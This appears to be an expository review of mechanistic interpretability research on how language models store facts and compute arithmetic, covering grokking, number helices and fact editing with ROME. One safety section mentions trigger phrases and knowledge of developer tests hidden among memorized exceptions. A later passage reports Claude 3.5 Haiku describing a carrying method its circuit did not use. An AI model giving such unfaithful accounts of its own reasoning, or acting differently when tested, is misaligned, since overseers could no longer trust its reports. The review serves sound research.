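# Memorized facts and compressible algorithms in large language models

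## Lookup tables, algorithms and the length of an explanation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next piece, given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on many billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the network predicts an enormous body of text well. Both memorized facts and general procedures help with this prediction. To continue "The capital of France is", the network must have stored a specific link between France and Paris, because it can't work out the answer from the capitals of other countries. To continue "417 + 385 =", it could in principle store a separate answer for every pair of numbers, but a procedure for adding would cover them all.

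The link between France and Paris works like an entry in a lookup table, which lists an output for each input with no rule connecting the entries. A procedure for adding is a shared mechanism, one computation that serves many inputs. The difference matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain from the inside how a network produces its outputs, because a mechanism can have an explanation far shorter than the list of its inputs and outputs, while a table of unrelated facts cannot. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) expresses the hope that the field could help prevent catastrophes as AI systems grow more powerful and harder to understand, so it matters how much of a network works like a lookup table and what that table contains.

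### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which uses it to compute an update and adds that update to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

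A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At the word "is" in the sentence about France, for example, it can bring in information from the position of "France". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets most of the negative results to zero or close to it, and multiplies the resulting numbers, called the activations of its neurons, by a second matrix. One can read this as a kind of storage, in which a neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector (a key) and the second matrix adds a fixed vector to the stream (a value). Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, credit earlier studies with finding that MLPs are crucial to recall, but still call the mechanisms of fact storage unclear.

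A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French" or "this name belongs to an athlete", that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction in the vector space. A circuit is a set of components that together compute something from features. In a series of posts on how language models recall facts, researchers at Google DeepMind describe the usual goal of the field as breaking a computation down into a graph of simple operations, each with inputs and outputs that can be understood in terms of features.

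### Description length and the counting argument

The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest description that is enough to reproduce it exactly. To make this precise, theorists define a description as a computer program that prints the object and halts. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a constant, which is negligible for long objects.

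Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line loop can print it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program will almost certainly just quote the sequence. The third is also irregular but has about four 0s for every 1, and this imbalance alone allows it to be compressed to roughly 0.72 bits per digit.

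An object is incompressible when no description of it is much shorter than the thing written out in full. Most objects are like this, and the proof needs only counting:

- There are 2^n binary sequences of length n.
- A description that saves more than k bits has at most n − k − 1 bits, and fewer than 2^(n−k) binary strings are that short.
- Each string describes at most one sequence, so fewer than one sequence in 2^k has such a description.

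For a saving of more than 20 bits, this is less than one in a million. A cleverer description language does not help if it is fixed before anyone sees the data. Grünwald points out that anyone who has seen the data can design a code in which the observed sequence is "1", but the codebook then contains the information.

Addition modulo 113, for example, works like a clock with 113 hours. The result for two numbers between 0 and 112 is their ordinary sum, minus 113 if that sum reaches 113. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. A line of Python can replace the table with a rule of about fifty characters, or 400 bits, and a small network trained on part of the table can learn a general method of its own. Going from 113 to 1,009 increases the table to around ten million bits and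 adds three characters to the program.

If every entry in a table of the original size is drawn at random, the chance that any program shortens it by even one per cent, about 870 bits, is below one in 2^870. The tables also differ when an entry is missing. Anyone who has worked out the rule can fill a gap in the addition table, but in the random table, knowing the other 12,768 entries doesn't improve the 1 in 113 chance of guessing correctly.

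Learning the random table is pure memorization, which Google DeepMind defines as a task where seen examples give no help with unseen ones beyond the base rates of the answers. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does little to help work out Donovan Mitchell's team. Base rates do allow some compression. If most athletes on a list play baseball, recording each athlete's sport takes fewer bits on average, just as recording each toss of a biased coin does. But no rule removes the need to specify which athletes play other sports.

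A random table is almost certain to be incompressible, but nobody can prove that a particular one is. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove that a specific string has a description length that high. On typical machines the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, far below 87,000. Even when a short rule exists, it may be infeasible to find. A pseudorandom generator is a short program, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without the secret seed can distinguish its output from chance in a realistic amount of computing time. Failure to find a rule may therefore partly reflect the limits of the people searching. It seems safe to conclude that no rule exists for birth dates, but much less safe to conclude the same about a model's trained parameters.

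### What "no explanation can compress it" means

The claim that no explanation can compress a table of facts applies to explanations that reproduce every output, but allowing some mistakes shortens the explanation only a little. By the standard formula for lossy coding, a description that gets nine in ten entries of the random table right still needs about 83 per cent of the full length.

Most explanations people want from each other, however, do not reproduce outputs. Somebody could explain in a couple of sentences that a model stores a table of athletes and their teams in certain MLP layers, that the last token of a name triggers the retrieval, and that a later circuit uses the team to finish the sentence. This account contains none of the table's entries, but researchers can still test whether it is true by disturbing the components it names.

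Any network can be described as a lookup table, even one that generalizes. Google DeepMind give the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits. If its inputs are restricted to the 70,000 images in the standard MNIST collection, one can write down each neuron as a list of its outputs on those images. For a neuron that detects a vertical edge, the list is exact but nearly useless, since "there is an edge on the left" conveys the pattern in a few words. They argue that a memorized table differs because the lookup has no second description in terms of meaningful intermediate steps.

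That argument is about how the lookup works, so we can still ask why the model gives the answers it does. To study this, the same team suggests influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to an output. The results would be uninteresting for a model trained only to reproduce a known table, but they could be informative for a language model, which learned its facts while learning to predict text in general.

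### Why a ZIP file explains nothing

Finding a regularity can make a description shorter, but a shorter description does not always improve understanding. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, a post for AI alignment researchers, relays an objection from a reader called jake_mendel to the idea that understanding is compression. A ZIP file of a network's weights is smaller than the weights, and quite likely smaller than anything current interpretability methods can produce, but having the file does not help anyone understand the network.

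One commenter guesses that ZIP saves space because trained weights follow something close to a bell curve, and the standard computer format for such numbers wastes bits on them. The commenter proposes compressing random bell-curve numbers arranged in the same shape to see whether they shrink as much. If they do, the saving comes from the number format rather than anything about the network.

A second reply is that ZIP works on the wrong object, because it shortens the list of weights while the thing to explain is what the weights do. Take a two-by-two matrix with the entries 0.588, −0.809, 0.809 and 0.588. A general-purpose compressor might halve its size, on the commenter's estimate. A person who recognizes a rotation needs only one angle. (The commenter gives 36 degrees, but the entries are the cosine and sine of 54.)

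The post proposes an extra condition, local decodability, which means that a reader can answer a question about a small part of the network by reading a small part of the description. An ordinary ZIP file doesn't meet this condition, because a reader must unpack everything from the start of a block. But the condition isn't enough, because cutting the file into smaller blocks largely satisfies it and makes the file somewhat larger but no easier to understand. The parts also have to mean something. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) comes closer to this by requiring that an explanation be accurate, concise and made of features that people can understand separately. It tested the idea on sparse autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. Features that stood for line segments gave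 shorter descriptions than features that stood for whole memorized digits or tiny fragments.

Something can also be fully understood without having a short description. The random table has no short description, but someone who knows how it came about has nothing further to understand about it. And a complete description may not explain anything. The training program and its data fully specify a model's weights, so they are enough to reproduce every output, but they don't explain why the model produces it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) puts causal explanation, rather than description length, at the centre of the field, and treats an explanation's fit to the model as something to assess in its own right. Description length is still useful as a lower limit on how short a complete explanation could be, but it doesn't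 determine whether anyone would understand that explanation.

### Verbatim text, facts, rules of thumb and skills

Real models rarely contain anything as clean as either of the two tables. Verbatim memorization, the word-for-word reproduction of training text, comes closest to the random table when the text itself is random. The usual example is a canary string, an arbitrary code that test-set makers put in their files so they can later check whether a model trained on them. Some models can recite these strings. In a comment on *Fact Finding*, the first post in the Google DeepMind series, LawrenceC counts this among the reasons for pessimism about the more ambitious forms of interpretability.

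A memorized speech takes less capacity to store than a canary string of the same length, because grammar and common phrasing already predict much of it and the model has to store only the rest. Reciting a string doesn't prove that the model has stored it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) notes that people can coerce a model into producing almost any string, so it measures how much information the model holds about its particular dataset, as distinct from the process that generated the data. At the paper's estimate of 3.64 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, the random table would fill about 24,000 parameters.

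Unlike verbatim text, a stored fact does not depend on particular wording. It links an entity, an attribute and a value (France, capital, Paris), and the model can produce the value without finding it in the prompt, however the question is phrased. Many facts are partly guessable, an intermediate case that Google DeepMind call "memorisation with rules of thumb". They give the example of English plurals, where a model can usually add an "s" but has to learn "children" separately. Facts can also help to predict one another, as a person's country helps to predict their first language, so storing them together takes less space than storing each alone.

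The two-part code that Grünwald describes suits such cases. It measures a dataset D by L(H) + L(D|H), the length of a rule H plus the length of the data once the rule is given. For the plurals, H is "add an s" and the second part is mainly a list of exceptions. For a skill such as addition, or copying a word from earlier in a text, H accounts for nearly all of the data, so little has to be listed. No rule shortens a canary string, so the whole string has to be listed.

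Finzi and colleagues turn this into a measure for observers with limited computing time. They take the program that gives the shortest two-part code within a time limit and call its length the "epiplexity" of the data, meaning the structure such an observer can extract. The length of the data's encoding given that program counts as randomness. A configuration file full of random access keys has high randomness and almost no epiplexity. The measure doesn't separate mechanisms from facts, however, because it applies to a whole body of data. A fact that recurs in thousands of documents, such as the capital of France, would count as structure even though no rule predicts it, because storing it once in the program takes fewer bits than encoding it every time.

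### The question for safety

If the part of a language model that is hard to explain is mostly stored knowledge, does leaving it unexplained matter for safety?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a decent case that a model of several terabytes is unlikely to fit into a one-paragraph explanation, and that if it did, a far smaller model would probably have been enough. But this argument does not distinguish memorized facts from algorithms. If a large share of the terabytes holds birth dates, quotations and the names of rivers, a short account of the mechanisms could leave these out and still cover whatever determines whether the model deceives its users or refuses a dangerous request.

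The same article makes a better argument that compression loses edge cases, where risks often arise. In the two-part code, the danger may be in the list of exceptions. An entry there could be a step in making a weapon, a phrase that makes the model behave differently, or a fact about how its developers test it. Each could take few bits and would not be hard to read for an inspector who already knew what to ask. Knowing what to ask is difficult because, with pure memorization, the entries an inspector has seen give no clue to the rest.

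Leaving stored knowledge as a black box, a component whose inputs and outputs are known but whose interior is unexplained, therefore rests on three assumptions that could be false. It assumes that the mechanisms that act on the facts can be explained even when the facts cannot, that the facts can be separated from those mechanisms in the parameters, and that no small set of facts is enough to make a model dangerous. Experiments on trained networks can test each assumption.

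## Addition in a small network and in language models

Addition modulo 113 follows a rule far shorter than its table. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied whether a small transformer would find such a rule when trained on part of the table. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. These dimensions imply about 225,000 parameters, roughly ten times as many as needed to memorize a random table the size of the full addition table. The network therefore had more than enough capacity to store every training answer separately.

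At first the network seems to have memorized the training pairs. It soon got all of them right but did poorly on pairs it had not seen, as a lookup table would. Training continued on the same data, and after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the final method from the network's weights and activations. The network represents numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it places the number a on a circle at k × a/113 of a full turn. The main network in the study uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so every number has a position on five circles.

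For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, ignoring whole turns, 50 lies at 22/113 of a turn and 80 lies at 103/113. They add up to 125/113 of a turn, which is the same position on the circle as 12/113, the position of 17, so no separate step is needed to subtract 113.

The network holds each position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It relies on two identities from school trigonometry, in which w stands for 2πk/113:

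- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Attention and the MLP together compute the right-hand sides. The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. Using only one frequency would leave near-ties. For example, at frequency 14 the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 and the correct answer 17 scores 1, but 25 scores −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals about 1.4.

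Waves in the weights could be a by-product of some other method. Ablation, which means deleting or overwriting part of a network and measuring what changes, gives more convincing evidence. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss, a measure of prediction error, much higher. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was noise. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas that each use a single frequency, accuracy did not change. When they removed ten directions from the MLP's output, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

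### How the rule replaced the table

Once they knew the final method, Nanda and colleagues looked for it earlier in training. At each stage, they deleted the five frequencies from the network's outputs and measured how well it still did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network did not use these frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, its results on the training pairs did not change, but they depended more and more on the five frequencies. The network was switching from stored answers to rotation during this period, but the switch was not visible in test accuracy.

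The jump came afterwards, when the network lost its memorized answers. Training included weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero. The rotation method needs less total weight than a list of memorized answers, so once the method worked, weight decay favoured it and gradually removed the list. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never generalized. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the networks improved on seen and unseen pairs together.

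For a while, the same weights held both a table of memorized answers and a general rule for addition, and researchers could measure the two separately. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the network as the sum of a memorizing part and a generalizing part, and hypothesizes that anything else has little effect on the loss. The separate measurements are encouraging for anyone who hopes to separate stored facts from mechanisms, but they depended on knowing exactly which five frequencies to look for.

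Earlier analyses found that networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 use all frequencies at once, which seemed to point to a messier and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this apparent messiness came from the analysis. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For instance, 7 is 3⁸ and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent rather than by size, the same kind of network again shows a few clean frequencies. Without this reordering, the network could easily be mistaken for one with no short explanation.

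### Explanations that shorten proofs

A neat explanation of a network may still be wrong or leave out something important. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a strict test in which the explanation is used to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, and the computation the proof needs is measured. The proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible, so a vague or mistaken explanation yields a poor guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this test as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

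The study used a simpler task than addition. A one-layer network without an MLP had to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies the number it attends to most. Without an explanation of how the network works, a proof requires running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The results below are averages over 151 trained networks.

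| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its parts and check each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of how the parts work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first step is well worth taking, since it saves a factor of four million and loses less than five percentage points. The second step saves another factor of sixteen and loses 25 points. Gross and colleagues trace much of this difficulty to small irregularities in the weights that fit no pattern. In practice these irregularities do little harm, but a proof that can't account for how they combine must assume the worst case at every stage, and the errors compound.

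### The step that resisted compression

This test reveals a gap in the explanation of the addition network. Nanda and colleagues identified the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. Confirming that step required running the MLP on every pair, so the explanation of the MLP was no shorter than a table.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing explanation for a similar network, which adds modulo 59 and always attends equally to both numbers. Equal attention averages the two numbers' points on each circle. The midpoint's angle is halfway between their angles, so the MLP has to double it to get the sum.

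No single neuron can do the doubling. Each one responds to the incoming angle shifted by an offset φ of its own, and contributes to the output a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues realized that adding up such neurons resembles a standard way of estimating the area under a curve, in which one fills the area with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral (here w is 2πk/59):

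∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The right-hand side is the score that the rotation method needs. One formula therefore replaces a separate description of each neuron.

The real neurons come within 3 to 5 per cent of this integral. Without trying every input, Yip and colleagues could only guarantee an error bound of 48 to 70 per cent, because they had no efficient way to account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. Any bound below 100 per cent still means that the explanation accounts for some of the network's behaviour. They trained the network from scratch 150 times, and the pattern appeared in most but not all of the runs.

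Looking inside the MLP also revealed a mechanism that earlier work had missed and that checking the outputs alone would not have shown. When two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction to double. Many neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, and this wave contributes most in these cases.

### A bag of heuristics

A general method would also be useful to a language model, since there are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000 alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a method in four openly available models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in which each number is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step.

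To find the parts that matter, they ran the model on one sum and overwrote one component at a time with its activations from a different sum. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to produce it.

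Most of these neurons follow recognizable rules. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond, for example, to an even first number or to results with a particular remainder. No single rule yields 158, but many of them raise its score slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a middle ground between an algorithm and memorized sums. Their automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

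They then switched neurons off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy, which started at 95 per cent, by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fit the rule, and generally by less on sums that did not. Removing the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum did much more damage than removing the same number of others. Sums the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than sums it got right, but together those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support.

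Pythia's training history shows nothing like grokking. Its developers published copies of the model from many stages of training, and the rules already accounted for most of the arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well.

These findings are good evidence that many separate neurons contribute to each answer, but weaker evidence against an algorithm. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 must depend systematically on both input numbers. Listing such neurons does not explain how the information reaches them in a usable form, which depends on how the model represents numbers.

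### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. In each model, the vector for a number combines a position along a line, which reflects the number's size, with positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 6, 16 and 26 share a position on the circle that repeats every 10. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and the full shape needs nine coordinates.

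In GPT-J, the researchers replaced a number's 4,096-entry vector with a reconstruction from these nine coordinates and measured how much of the correct answer's score this restored. The helix restored 7.2 units, compared with 8.3 for the original vector and 6.1 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the answer, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result.

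Later layers of GPT-J appear to use this shape. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and the layers after that turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard this as a version of the rotation method from the small network, but they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities, but a stored table of combinations could also produce the helix for the sum.

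The helix and the heuristics may largely be two descriptions of the same neurons. GPT-J and Pythia appear in both studies. A neuron that responds to even numbers uses the helix's circle of period 2, and one that responds to a range of results could be using its line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons rise and fall with the same four periods as the helix. Inputs calculated from the helix gave about 75 per cent of the accuracy that the real inputs gave.

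### One sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, computes a sum. Because individual neurons often serve several unrelated functions, the researchers replaced the MLPs with a substitute built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then altered those features in the real model to check the result. The method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so its success on addition is not typical.

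For 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once:

1. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for the last digits, 6 and 9, activate a feature for that particular pair, which in turn activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. The paths then meet. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and the model answers 95.

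The exact path uses a lookup table. The model has in effect memorized the last digit of the sum for each pair of digits. The rough path only has to be accurate enough to choose between 85, 95 and 105. No part of this circuit carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. That was a plausible account of how people add, but it wasn't evidence of what happened inside the model.

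The addition table is part of a mechanism that the model shares across contexts. The entry for 6 and 9, for example, is active in much more than written sums. It is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes that starts at minute 6 should end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the model uses the result of the addition as an intermediate step towards 27.

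### Looking up or calculating

None of these researchers claims that models store whole sums, but they disagree about whether the method models use counts as an algorithm. On one reading, arithmetic is mostly lookup, with many memorized rules whose combined effect usually favours the right answer. On the other, models run a real algorithm that is fragile because it depends on approximate quantities that can drift. For example, if the circuit above produced a rough estimate of 89 instead of 92, the nearest candidate would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by exactly ten.

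The second reading fits the evidence somewhat better. The steps happen in a definite order, nine coordinates carry most of the information the calculation needs, and the same components work in settings as different as sums and citations. The mistakes don't favor either reading, since both predict weak support for the correct answer.

But if this is an algorithm, it is much narrower than a line of Python, which can add numbers of any length. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix captured less than the standard statistical summary. All the models here also treat short numbers as single tokens. A model that reads numbers digit by digit would also need a way to combine the digits, and both Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that their conclusions might not apply to such a model.

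The question was still open in April 2026, when *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared the heuristic and algorithmic accounts and concluded that a unified understanding was lacking. The language models described here all date from 2024 or earlier. The experiments concern answers given in one step, so they provide little evidence about models that write out their working first.

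Either way, the skill includes a small table. There are 100 pairs of last digits, or 55 if order does not matter, and each answer takes about 3.3 bits, so the 55-entry table takes less than 200 bits. A table of all two-digit sums would take about 76,000 bits. The last digits also follow a rule, addition modulo 10, but replacing such a short table with the rule would save almost nothing. A researcher can read every entry, so there is no need to treat the table as a black box.

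Addition can't be explained without this table, but a sharp division between facts and mechanisms would wrongly class it as stored knowledge, separate from the mechanism. That misclassification may help explain why arithmetic suffers when researchers remove low-curvature weights to erase memorized text.

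## Where the Eiffel Tower is: the path from a name to a stored fact

The addition circuit needs only a small table of last digits, but a model needs a great deal of knowledge about places and people, and most of it follows no rule. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model has to find the stored link to Paris among all the others. Researchers traced this path mainly between 2022 and 2024, in models small by today's standards, such as GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the broad outline but changes parts of the explanation.

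### Joining the pieces of a name

A model may receive the name as the tokens "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", none of which refers to the monument on its own. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "Tower" is the first position where the whole name is available.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how Llama2-7B joins the pieces of ordinary words. They took 10,000 words that the model receives in several pieces and shuffled the pieces to make nonsense words. A simple classifier could tell real words from nonsense with up to 89 per cent accuracy from the activations at the last piece, but only 61 per cent from those at the second-to-last, so it was responding to complete words and not just to pieces that often occur together. They also inserted the last piece's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word.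 The model wrote out the full word in 64 per cent of cases when the vector came from layers 5 to 7. No layer's vector worked for about 23 per cent of the words.

In the first two layers, the last piece of a word attends strongly to the pieces before it. MLPs then add a vector for the whole word. The attention step seems to be a general mechanism. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) explained several aspects of it from GPT-2's first-layer attention weights, without running the model on any text. But combining particular pieces into a word requires a stored entry for that word. Kaplan and colleagues call this store a "soft" lexicon, because several vectors combine to represent a word and more than one layer may store it.

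### Adding what the model knows about the tower

To find out where a fact enters the computation, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the first run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the name, which usually makes the model lose the right answer.
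3. In the third, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the test on a two-layer model trained on synthetic facts, where the first MLP layer mattered more than the second.

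In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined what the vector at the last token of a subject's name contains. They converted it into a ranking of the model's vocabulary and checked what share of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off the early MLPs at the last token of the name, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

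Because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, the model collects these attributes before it processes the words that specify which one is needed. By the end of "The Eiffel Tower", the vector can already encode Paris, iron and Gustave Eiffel. These experiments do not explain how the MLPs get from the name to the attributes. Google DeepMind later tried to work this out neuron by neuron for athletes and their sports.

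### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues proposed that the second matrix of an MLP works as an associative memory. The neuron activations at the last name token form a key k, and multiplying the matrix W by this key gives a value v that carries the entity's attributes. One matrix holds many such pairs at once. To test the idea, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which adds a new pair k\*, v\* by changing the matrix to

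Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia, records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. That number is small when the two keys have little in common beyond what most keys share, so the edit should leave most other facts unchanged.

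To move Seattle's Space Needle to Paris, for example, the researchers average the key for "Space Needle" across 50 random openings. They then search for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". They tested 7,500 such false facts on GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, down from 78.1 per cent before the edit. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but its text about the physicist Robert Millikan still placed him in astronomy.

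This is good evidence that changing one matrix can act like changing one fact, but weaker evidence that the model stores its own facts this way. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a model that is not a transformer, explains that the method starts from the observation that any linear transformation can be treated as an associative memory.

### Moving the answer to the end

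The model predicts the city at the final "of", so information about the tower has to reach that position. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the name cut the right answer's probability by 35 to 45 per cent, while blocking the name cut it by up to 60 per cent, with the effect in later layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the question first and then the information about the entity.

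In 68.2 per cent of prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last position ranked the eventual answer first in the whole vocabulary. In those layers, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector, so attention was selecting it from many other attributes.

Attention also stores some facts. In 30 per cent of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose weights linked part of the name to the answer. Some heads held hundreds of such links. This is consistent with a later proof by Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), cited in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), that a one-layer transformer can make up for less storage in its MLP with more storage in attention.

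Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked at what individual heads contribute in Pythia-2.8b. One of their prompts asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in. They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read the name and raise the scores of its attributes, whatever the question is. One still raises "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
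- Relation heads read the question and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the name is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of countries in general.

Most of these contributions could not give the right answer alone, but France gains from both the name and the question, so it ranks highest. The "bag of heuristics" in arithmetic works similarly, with many weak rules that together favor one number. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the name.

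### One map for many facts

If a model retrieves many facts in the same way, one simple formula should describe the retrieval for all of them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with a formula for each relation, such as "plays the instrument":

o ≈ βWs + b

Here, s is the vector at the last token of the name in a middle layer, o is the final vector, which the model converts into its answer, and β is a scaling factor. The researchers calculated the matrix W and the constant vector b from just eight examples, then checked whether the formula gave the same answers as the model for other names.

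They tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. For 48 per cent of the relations, the formula matched the model's answer for most names. It did much worse when applied to the name's vector from before the early layers, which suggests that those layers supply much of the information. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched more than 6 per cent of the model's answers for that relation.

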